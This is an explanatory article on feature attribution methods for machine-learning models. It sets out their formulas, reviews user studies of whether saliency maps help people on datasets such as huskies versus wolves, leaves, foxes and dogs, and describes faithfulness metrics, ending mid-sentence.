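# Why feature attribution methods succeed on some datasets and fail on others

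## What feature attribution methods compute, and what counts as success

A feature attribution method scores each part of an input for its contribution to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. For an image, the scores form a heatmap called an attribution map or saliency map. People use these methods when they want to know why a model made a prediction, for example which region of a scan led to a diagnosis or which entries on an application led a bank's model to refuse a loan.

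The same attribution method can help people on one dataset and not on another. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attribution maps helped people learn to predict the outputs of image classifiers. Maps helped with a classifier that separated huskies from wolves and with one that separated two plant families by their leaves. None of the six methods helped with a classifier that separated two species of fox from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Whether the fox result is a failure of the methods depends on what they compute and what people wanted from them.

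### The methods and their formulas

Given an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, a model assigns a score $f(x)$ to the output being explained, such as "wolf". Several methods start from the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly.

Saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed for image classifiers, is the size of the gradient:

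$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would move the output a lot.

Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the value of the feature:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In Gradient × Input, a feature needs both a steep gradient and a large value to get a high attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives the signed version. Colin and colleagues give a formula with the norm of the gradient, which doesn't distinguish a bright pixel that lowers the model's output from one that raises it. Two papers can therefore report results for "Gradient × Input" that come from different computations.

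Integrated Gradients comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It requires a reference input $x'$, which stands for the absence of the features (most papers call it a baseline). The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

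Integrated gradients divides the change in output between a reference input $x'$ and the real input $x$ among the features. The shares add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, because integrating the gradient along a path from $x'$ to $x$ gives the total change in output. The gradient at $x$ alone doesn't guarantee this, and it can be zero for a feature that changed the output substantially (saturation). In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

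SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise $\varepsilon$ added:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left(\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The averaging removes much of the speckle in a raw gradient map. SmoothGrad also has two versions. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average above is the exact gradient of a smoothed copy of the model, while the average of absolute gradients is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

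Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid that records where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer, weights each feature map by its average gradient over the $Z$ cells of the grid, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

$$\phi_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

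The map is bright where filters that favour the class were active.

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and watched the classifier's output. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ replaced by a reference value such as black, then

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

and the score of a patch is how far the output falls when the patch disappears.

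LIME makes many copies of the input with different features switched off, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results:

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features stay on, $x_z$ is the corresponding copy, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated fits. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

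SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $N$ be the set of all features. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added. An exact calculation for $d$ features takes on the order of $2^d$ evaluations, so for most models software estimates the score from a sample.

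Saliency, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad score individual pixels. Occlusion scores patches, which were a tenth of the image size in the experiments of Colin and colleagues. Grad-CAM scores the cells of the last feature map, which are far fewer than the pixels, and then interpolates the result to the size of the image. The smooth outline of a hot region in a Grad-CAM map therefore comes from the interpolation and does not locate anything precisely. LIME and SHAP score whatever units the user chooses to switch on and off. These units are the columns in a table and usually segments of similar pixels in an image, since even a 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels and no computer can go through all their subsets.

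### A linear model with two right answers

For the model $f(a, b) = 3a + b$ at the input $(1, 2)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the reference input, the output is 5. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$ everywhere, so Saliency and SmoothGrad both return 3 and 1. Gradient × Input returns $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $1 \times 2 = 2$. Integrated Gradients also returns 3 and 2. Occlusion does too, because setting $a$ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2 and setting $b$ to zero lowers it to 3. SHAP also returns 3 and 2, as does LIME if it has no penalty and removes features by setting them to zero. Grad-CAM does not apply because the model has no feature maps.

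Both pairs of numbers are correct. The pair 3 and 1 describes how the output would respond to a small change in each feature, while the pair 3 and 2 divides the current output of 5 between the features. The two methods can also rank the features differently. At the input $(1, 4)$, the gradient is still 3 and 1, but the output divides into 3 and 4. Someone who wants to change a decision could therefore reasonably want a different method from someone who wants to explain it.

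The reference input matters just as much. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the usual SHAP value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* If the averages of $a$ and $b$ in the data are both 1, the attributions at $(1, 2)$ become 0 and 1, even though the model and input are the same as before. All the credit goes to $b$ because $a$ equals its average and $b$ does not.

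Choosing a reference is harder for images. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, on which an object classifier gives a score near zero, and a vector of zeros for text. But Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black reference every black pixel gets a score of zero, even where the model recognises a cat by its black fur. Alternatives include the average image (for ImageNet, a uniform grey), a blurred copy of the input, and a sample of real training images. Any of these can also create off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model saw in training, such as a photograph with a grey square in the middle.

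When a model is nonlinear, methods can disagree even when they use the same reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(a, b) = \min(a, b)$ at $(1, 3)$ with reference $(0, 0)$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $a$, because $a$ is the smaller value at every step along the line from the reference to the input. Averaging over the orders in which features can be added, as SHAP does, gives each feature one half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A low correlation does not by itself show that any of the methods misdescribed the model.

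### Three meanings of success

An attribution succeeds as a description of the model if it is faithful, meaning it accurately reflects what the model does with the input. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines this in terms of the model's "reasoning process", while *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) refers to the model's behaviour for a particular input. The difference matters when two networks return the same output on every input but compute it through different internal steps. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions for two such networks, which fits the definition based on behaviour. Grad-CAM can fail this requirement because it depends on the feature maps inside the network.

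Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An attribution loses information by reducing a complicated function to one number per feature, so a critic can nearly always find an input on which it misleads. They would rather know where a method is faithful enough to use, and suggest that a method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. If they are right, we should expect uneven results across datasets. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure, however. Shanklin and colleagues explain that existing tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders because the general requirement does not specify which comparisons should count.

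An attribution can also succeed by picking out what matters in the data, whatever one particular model does with it. Chen and colleagues draw this line for SHAP, where it comes down to the meaning of "unknown" in $v(S)$. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values drawn without regard to the known ones. The observational version fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones:

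$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\, f(x_S, X_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big)$$

Here $X$ is a random input from the data and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. The two versions are equal when the features are independent but can differ widely otherwise.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP correctly gave body mass index a score of zero, since the model did not use it. Observational SHAP gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model did use. That score is false as a description of the model's formula but informative about the data. Chen and colleagues point out that the same effect could expose a model that relies on a sensitive attribute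 its developers had removed.

Chen and colleagues then compared interventional and observational SHAP values on tasks that suit each. For loan applicants, they ranked the features by SHAP value, set them to their averages one at a time in that order, and tracked the predicted risk of default, which fell much faster under the interventional ranking. That result was close to guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression lowers the log odds by exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the interventional score. A better test used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, from which they simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the interventional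 one. Switching to an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, improved the interventional ranking by a similar amount, so the choice of model was part of the problem.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that the same prediction has several Shapley values, which differ in how they use the model and the training data. At the extreme, *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from data and predictions alone, with no access to the model, so its only possible target is truth to the data. Conversely, an attribution that is faithful to the model may give a high score to a feature unrelated to the label. The model uses such a feature, called a suppressor variable, to cancel noise in another feature.

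The remaining kind of success is practical: the attribution helps a person do something. The task might be to find a bug, contest a decision or judge when to rely on a prediction. Colin and colleagues chose one that applies to any classifier. Participants study a set of inputs with the model's outputs and the explanations, and afterwards predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Utility is their accuracy relative to a no-explanation condition, in which other participants study the same inputs and outputs alone:

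$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after study with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after study without explanations}}$$

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The target is always the model's output, even when that output is wrong, so recognizing a wolf in an image earns no credit by itself.

An explanation can be faithful or useful without being both. Colin and colleagues remark that a full list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could learn anything from it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text classifier whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and reject the others, so they make better decisions even though every map is false about the model. These heatmaps would not help in the experiments of Colin and colleagues,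 because the explanations are hidden during the test and participants must rely on a rule they have learned about the model.

### Why agreement with people is none of these

Many evaluations also judge attributions by their plausibility, meaning how convincing they look to people or how closely they match what people marked as important. For images, the typical test computes the share of the attribution that falls inside a box an annotator drew around the object. The test is easy to run, and a high share looks like success.

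Overlap with an annotator's box is poor evidence of faithfulness, because the annotator marks what a person would look at and the model may use other parts of the image. The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, so a faithful map for it would highlight the snow and overlap poorly with a box around the animal. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients highlighted pixels of the leaf as well as the insect. That may be an error of the method, or the model may have used the leaf, and comparing the map with a box cannot distinguish the two. People's ratings of the maps are no better as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

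An annotator's box also doesn't record which features of the data predict the label. If most wolves in a dataset stand in snow, snow predicts the label, but annotators don't include it when they outline a wolf. Colin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which scores on annotation benchmarks did not correlate with how well attribution methods supported human decisions.

Plausibility can even do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it, and they regard this as possibly the worst case. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they treat plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, since people also explain things to justify themselves and to persuade. They call pursuing plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

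## Where attribution maps have helped people, and where they have not

Researchers test whether attribution maps help by giving people a task and comparing those who see maps with those who don't. The results are mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. Of the 47 studies with a comparison group that saw no explanations, 26 reported a benefit, 33 a null result and 14 harm. These add up to more than 47 because one study often reports several outcomes, such as a benefit for one method and none for another.

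Most of these studies used a single dataset, so they provide little evidence about why a method succeeds on one dataset and fails on another. Two papers in the review, however, gave people the same task on different datasets.

### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each dataset had eight conditions of about 30 people each: six attribution methods, a no-explanation condition and a control. Each person took part in only one condition.

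The experiment had three sessions. In each session, participants studied five images, each shown with the classifier's prediction and, except in the no-explanation condition, a heatmap. They then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without heatmaps. The five studied examples stayed available during the test, so participants relied less on memory. Each participant studied 15 images and made 21 predictions in total.

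Participants had to take the test without heatmaps because a heatmap can give away the answer. If a method only encoded the predicted class, people could read the class off the map and score perfectly without learning anything about the classifier. Participants also never saw the true labels, only the classifier's predictions.

Colin and colleagues defined utility as accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them. They calculated it after 5, 10 and 15 training images and combined the results into one score. With Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, people averaged 82.5% accuracy over the three sessions, compared with 61.6% in the no-explanation condition, a utility of 1.34.

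Any heatmap might make people look harder at the images, even if it explains nothing. To account for this, people in the control condition saw maps of the visually conspicuous parts of each image, which a program computed without using the classifier.

The other precaution concerns prior knowledge. Someone who can tell a wolf from a husky would predict an accurate classifier well without having understood it. For the huskies and wolves, and again for the foxes, Colin and colleagues chose the images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A participant who simply named the right animal would then score 50%. They took less care with the leaves, since they did not expect lay people to know any botany. (An appendix describes the balancing as though it applied to every dataset.)

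### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The utility scores were as follows, with 1 meaning no difference from the no-explanation condition.

| Method | Husky vs. wolf | Leaves | Kit fox vs. red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
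| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For the huskies and wolves, Colin and colleagues used a biased set of photographs so that the network, InceptionV1, classified by the background. The rule, snow or grass, is easy to state once someone knows where to look. After five training images, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted the network's classification correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people without maps. People without maps reached only 62.9% after 15 images, so most of them had probably not worked out the rule. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad did significantly better than the no-explanation condition. The other three methods scored above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

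The leaves came from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, which the researchers picked because people cannot tell them apart by outline. Participants had to notice finer details, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, though the overall effect was about half as large as with the wolves.

Part of the benefit of maps on leaves was that people learned faster. People without maps were also learning the distinction, reaching 70.1% after five images and 78.6% after fifteen. Saliency users led them by 13 points after the first session but by only 4 after the last, while SmoothGrad users kept a lead of about 8 points.

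Saliency tied for the lowest score on the wolves and for the highest on the leaves, while Grad-CAM fell from first place to the middle. Colin and colleagues suspect that the size of the relevant features explains the change. The reversal is uncertain, though, because five of the six methods scored between 1.10 and 1.13 on the leaves. Saliency significantly outperformed the no-explanation condition and Grad-CAM did not, but that doesn't establish that the two methods differ.

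On the foxes, no method scored above 1, and the eight conditions did not differ significantly. With about 30 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But people without maps also learned hardly anything from the 15 examples about how the network chose between kit fox and red fox. They scored 58.8% in both the first and last sessions.

Colin and colleagues label the fox results "ImageNet", which is misleading if taken literally, because the experiment used only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They chose these two species because the network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, confused them often enough that half of the images could be ones it misclassified.

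The network and the purpose of the explanations changed along with the images. On the wolves people had to detect a deliberate bias, on the leaves to learn a successful strategy, and on the foxes to understand errors. A biased network makes its errors by a simple rule, whereas the errors of a ResNet-50 on similar foxes may not follow any rule short enough for a person to learn. If so, other kinds of explanation might also have failed. The experiment cannot separate this possibility from the one that Colin and colleagues favour, which is that maps fail when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. (They found that low faithfulness scores did not account for the failure.)

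Control heatmaps that ignored the classifier did not produce the same gains on the wolf and leaf tasks, so the gains did not come merely from showing people a heatmap. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The scores of 0.95 and 0.94 are consistent with this, but on the leaves the control group did slightly better than the group without maps.

Other work on misclassified images is consistent with the fox result. Shen and Huang (2020) showed people heatmaps from three methods and asked them to identify the wrong label that a network had given an ImageNet photograph. According to Müller, the maps lowered accuracy when the network had confused similar-looking classes or relied on a correlated background. They made no difference when the network had named another object in the picture. The lower accuracy on background errors weakens the conclusion, drawn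 from the wolf example, that maps reliably expose a reliance on background. In Shen and Huang's task, though, people had to name the wrong label and did not get a series of examples from which to learn a rule.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) reused the three datasets and the utility score to evaluate concept-based explanations, which show what kind of visual pattern a network responds to as well as where it is. Müller counts *CRAFT* as further evidence that attribution maps help with the leaves and fail with the foxes. However, *CRAFT* is not an independent replication, because it shares its datasets and four authors with the original experiment.

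Attribution maps can also help people while leaving them with a poor understanding of the model. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the network to the pixels. People who saw the maps predicted the network's outputs more accurately than people who didn't, but they still got only 60.7% right.

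### One network on everyday objects and on dogs

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) removed one of these complications by using the same network, a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, for two sets of images. The first set was drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include everyday objects and animals. The second came from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 of the ImageNet classes, all dog breeds that most people cannot name.

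The task differed from that of Colin and colleagues. Participants saw an image, the network's label and its confidence in that label, and decided whether the label was correct. They read a short definition of the class and saw three typical examples before each question. Any explanation stayed on the screen while they decided. The score therefore measures how well a person and a network work together, and someone could do well without learning how the network behaves.

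Each of 320 lay participants worked in one of five conditions. Some saw only the confidence score, with no explanation. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map or a map from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small portion of the image that produces the highest score for the label. Another group saw a heatmap of the most prominent object, computed by a program with no access to the ResNet-34. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class most similar to the input, as measured by the network's internal features. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Saliency, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Their results therefore cover only attribution methods that highlight broad regions.

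For each dataset, the study used 150 images that the network labelled correctly, 150 that it mislabelled, and 150 adversarial images, which have tiny alterations designed to make the network mislabel them. The table gives the percentage accuracy for all the images and for the natural images alone.

| What people saw | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, natural | Dogs, all | Dogs, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
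| Confidence only | 72.4 | 73.2 | 61.7 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 | 58.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 73.4 | 56.7 | 55.7 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 72.3 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 76.6 | 57.2 | 56.7 |

On ImageNet, similar images helped people more than Grad-CAM or the map of the prominent object did, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On the dog images, people with Extremal Perturbation maps or similar images did significantly worse than people with confidence scores alone, while Grad-CAM made no significant difference. Among the attribution methods, then, only the Extremal Perturbation result supports the statement by Nguyen and colleagues that visual explanations hurt accuracy on dogs.

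These accuracies depend heavily on the mix of images. The network was wrong on two thirds of the selection, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dogs. With such a mix, anything that makes people more willing to accept a label lowers their score. On the natural dog images, people accepted 67% of the labels with confidence scores alone, 69% with Grad-CAM and 73% with either Extremal Perturbation or similar images. The groups that accepted the most labels were the least accurate. Much of the apparent harm may therefore come from people agreeing more readily with the network rather than from confusion about dogs.

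Real photographs contain far fewer errors. To estimate accuracy on the original datasets, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the natural images into six bins, according to whether the network was right and whether the image was easy, medium or hard. Easy images were those with high confidence in a correct label or low confidence in a wrong one, and hard images were the reverse. They then weighted the accuracy in each bin by the bin's share of the dataset:

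$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \sum_{B,\,P} R_{B,P} \cdot \text{Acc}_{B,P}$$

where $B$ is the difficulty, $P$ is whether the prediction was correct, $R_{B,P}$ is the share of such images and $\text{Acc}_{B,P}$ is people's accuracy on them.

In the balanced selection of natural images from ImageNet, no group with heatmaps led the confidence-only group by more than 0.7 points. But after weighting, the best group with heatmaps reached 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for the confidence-only group. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold reached 80.8%.

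Most of that gain came from people accepting correct labels more often. When the network was right and confident, people accepted its label 92% of the time with confidence scores alone, 98% with Grad-CAM, and 96% with the map of the prominent object. The prominent-object map does not depend on the network but produced much of the same increase, so information about the network cannot explain all of Grad-CAM's effect.

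On the dog images, people with confidence scores had a weighted accuracy below the automatic rule's 81.1%, whether or not they also saw heatmaps, so the maps can't fully explain the shortfall. The group shown similar images came first with 82.9%, although it had been next to last in the balanced selection. Grad-CAM also looks better after weighting. About 71% of the dog images are easy and correctly labelled, and on these Grad-CAM users were right 90% of the time, against 87% for the confidence-only group. Calculated from the published accuracies for all six bins, Grad-CAM's weighted accuracy is at least two points higher than that of confidence scores alone. The same answers can therefore support opposite conclusions about a map, depending on how often the network errs.

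Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor results on dogs to a lack of prior knowledge. Their participants said they knew the class in 79% of the ImageNet trials but only 43% of the dog trials, which fits that explanation. On ImageNet, participants scored 0.5 to 6.4 points higher on classes they said they knew. On dogs, however, the difference was about two points at most, and in three of the five conditions they did better on breeds they said they didn't know. People may recognise a breed's name without being able to tell the breed from its closest relatives, so the self-reports neither confirm nor rule out the explanation.

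They also tested whether a map's overlap with an annotator's box predicts how accurate people are when they see the map. One metric checks whether the brightest point of the map falls inside the box, another measures the shared area, and a third counts a map as correct if the overlap is more than half. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, these metrics correlated weakly with human accuracy, between 0.15 and 0.22. For Extremal Perturbation, and for both methods on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Only about two people saw each image with each kind of explanation, so the accuracy for a single image is very noisy, which alone would push the correlations towards zero. The result does not prove that overlap is irrelevant, but it does not support using overlap in place of a user study.

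In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, those shown similar images were also more accurate (76.7%) than those shown Grad-CAM (68.0%). The two groups had only five and six people, and nobody worked from confidence scores alone, so the follow-up cannot show whether Grad-CAM helped the experts.

### What changed the outcome across 68 studies

The fox and dog experiments both involve similar animals, but people have different tasks in each. Müller calls a task AI-focused if people have to predict or judge the network, as in the fox experiment, and image-focused if they use the network's help to decide what an image shows, as in the dog experiment. Benefits were more common in AI-focused tasks.

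Maps helped most consistently when people used them to look for bugs and biases. In interview studies, developers described using maps to check which features a network relied on and to form hypotheses about its weaknesses. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, though they did not reject it outright. The maps helped only when the model had learned a misleading correlation. When the problem was wrong training labels, damaged weights or unfamiliar kinds of input, people tended to ignore the maps and judge the model by its predicted labels.

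The instructions alone do not determine whether maps help. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's output in all three of their experiments, but the results differed. Müller therefore also sorts the studies by what people had to work out, and concludes that maps help when knowing which parts of the image the network uses is enough to solve the task. This is plausible, but she derived her factors from the same studies they are meant to explain. A stronger test would be to classify new tasks before anyone knows the results.

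In image tasks, attribution maps did not usually help people recognise everyday objects, and medical experts seldom classified scans better with them. In a study by Chu and colleagues, maps did not help people estimate a person's age from a photograph, and people did no worse with distorted maps than with proper ones. Müller suggests that people already know where to look on a face but cannot work out an age from the wrinkles.

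In two studies, however, people who used maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart later classified new images more accurately. This resembles the success on leaves. In a chess study, one kind of map helped experienced players choose moves, while two others led them to choose worse moves by highlighting too few or too many positions.

Some of the reported benefits are only improvements over guessing. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested Grad-CAM on ImageNet and on a set of bird species. It hid the class names, showed people four possible predictions with a heatmap for each, and asked them to pick the correct one. Hiding the names stops people from relying on what they already know, but it also leaves them only the heatmaps to tell the options apart. Müller counts the results as a benefit for both everyday objects and birds because people did better than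 the 25% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 40% as an example. Their participants also found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

Attribution maps tend to do poorly in more demanding comparisons. Standard maps did worse than extended versions or other kinds of explanation in 19 of 25 studies. However, researchers ran many of these studies to promote a new method, so the comparisons were not always neutral.

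Müller finds that whether maps help also depends on whether the network is right. In AI-focused tasks, maps helped mostly when the network was wrong, perhaps because they show people that the network can fail on an image people find easy. In image-focused tasks, maps helped only when the network was right, since a map for a wrong label directs attention to misleading parts of the image. In one medical study, maps helped physicians detect a disease in patients who had it but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

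The evidence for this pattern is uneven. The foxes are an exception on the AI-focused side, because half of the predictions were wrong and the maps still did not help. On the image-focused side, Müller relies on the medical study, the two studies of category learning, and the leaf experiments of Colin and colleagues and *CRAFT*, but she elsewhere classes the leaf experiments as AI-focused.

The choice of method mattered less than one might expect. About half of the 68 studies found that people performed better with some explanation methods than with others, but most studies compared several methods, and the count includes methods that do not produce attribution maps. The clearest differences appeared when people had to recognise an object from only the segments a method had kept. In several other tasks, the choice of method made no difference, and even maps that highlighted the wrong area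 often did no harm.

The wolf experiment looks like a counterexample, with utility scores from 1.06 to 1.34. To reconcile the two results, Müller suggests that if location doesn't help with a task, a more accurate map of locations won't help either, and differences between methods will appear only in tasks where location matters.

The evidence is thinnest on the properties of the images themselves, which bear most directly on why datasets differ. In an earlier experiment by Müller and colleagues, people could easily classify a highlighted segment when a single object defined the class, but found it harder when the class depended on the arrangement of several objects or on the whole scene. Only Colin and colleagues examined how similar the features that separate two classes are, and their three experiments also differed in other ways. Only one study looked at expertise in the subject of the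 images. Only 53% of the studies reported any statistical analysis of performance, and Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods, so her counts show that an outcome occurred but not how large or reliable it was.

Her search ended in February 2024. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a later study in which 65 graduate students judged gradient maps for two datasets, one of small pictures of clothing and the other of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They rated whether each map gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification, but did not have to predict anything. Such ratings are a poor guide to usefulness because people often like explanations that do not improve their performance.

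*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) isolates the effect of heatmap correctness. Participants learn to predict the output of a simulated classifier of time series, such as sensor readings plotted over time, from heatmaps that overlap the truly relevant stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person is randomly assigned to see only one level of correctness. The classifier's rule is the same for everyone, so a difference between the groups beyond chance would have to come from the heatmaps. Isolating the effect of the dataset is harder. Nguyen and colleagues kept the network and the task the same, but moving from everyday objects to dogs changed both what people knew and how similar the classes looked.

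## How faithfulness is measured

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a trained neural network unless experimenters have planted a feature, so we usually cannot check whether an attribution is faithful to the model by comparing it with the correct one. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, first tried to create correct attribution maps by generating images from simple rules. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

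Mathematical requirements cannot replace a test of faithfulness. A map that gives every pixel the same score is useless, but Tomsett and colleagues point out that it satisfies several of the proposed axioms, including the rule that two networks with identical outputs must receive identical attributions.

Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They change the input, record how the model's output changes, and compute a faithfulness score from how well that change fits the attribution. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) separates such scores from measures of an explanation's usefulness to people, its complexity and robustness.

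In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the model's output for the class it predicted on the original input, and the class stays the same throughout the test. The attribution of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$. For a set of features $S$, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with those features removed, and $x_{+S}$ is the input with only those features kept. Removing a feature usually means replacing it with a reference value, such as black for a pixel.

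### Removing and restoring pixels in order

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two metrics called Deletion and Insertion. For Deletion, a program ranks the pixels of an image by their attributions and sets the highest-ranked batch to zero. It runs the model on the altered image and records the probability of the original class. It then blacks out the next batch, and continues until the whole image is black. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities:

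$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f\big(x_{\setminus S(t)}\big)\,dt$$

where $S(t)$ is the fraction $t$ of pixels with the highest attributions. A lower score is better, because the probability should collapse early if the top pixels really carried the prediction.

Insertion runs the other way. The program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again beginning with the highest-ranked:

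$$\text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 f\big(x_{+S(t)}\big)\,dt$$

Here a higher score is better, because the right pixels should bring the prediction back quickly.

Petsiuk and colleagues started the Insertion test from a blurred image because a classifier may see a balloon when an oval patch is restored on a plain background. A blurred background has no sharp edges to cause such mistakes. In the Deletion test, they blacked out pixels because blurring a small patch removes too little, since a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. Both tests still produce off-distribution inputs, and the model's output on these may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary photographs.

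An older metric, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), follows the same curve as Deletion but averages the loss of output over the first $L$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S_k})\big)$$

where $S_k$ holds the features removed by step $k$. A higher AOPC is better. The test also works in reverse, by removing the *least* relevant pixels first. The output should then hold up for longer, so a lower AOPC is better.

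Petsiuk and colleagues used Deletion and Insertion to evaluate their own attribution method, RISE, which covers random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two metrics put four methods in the same order:

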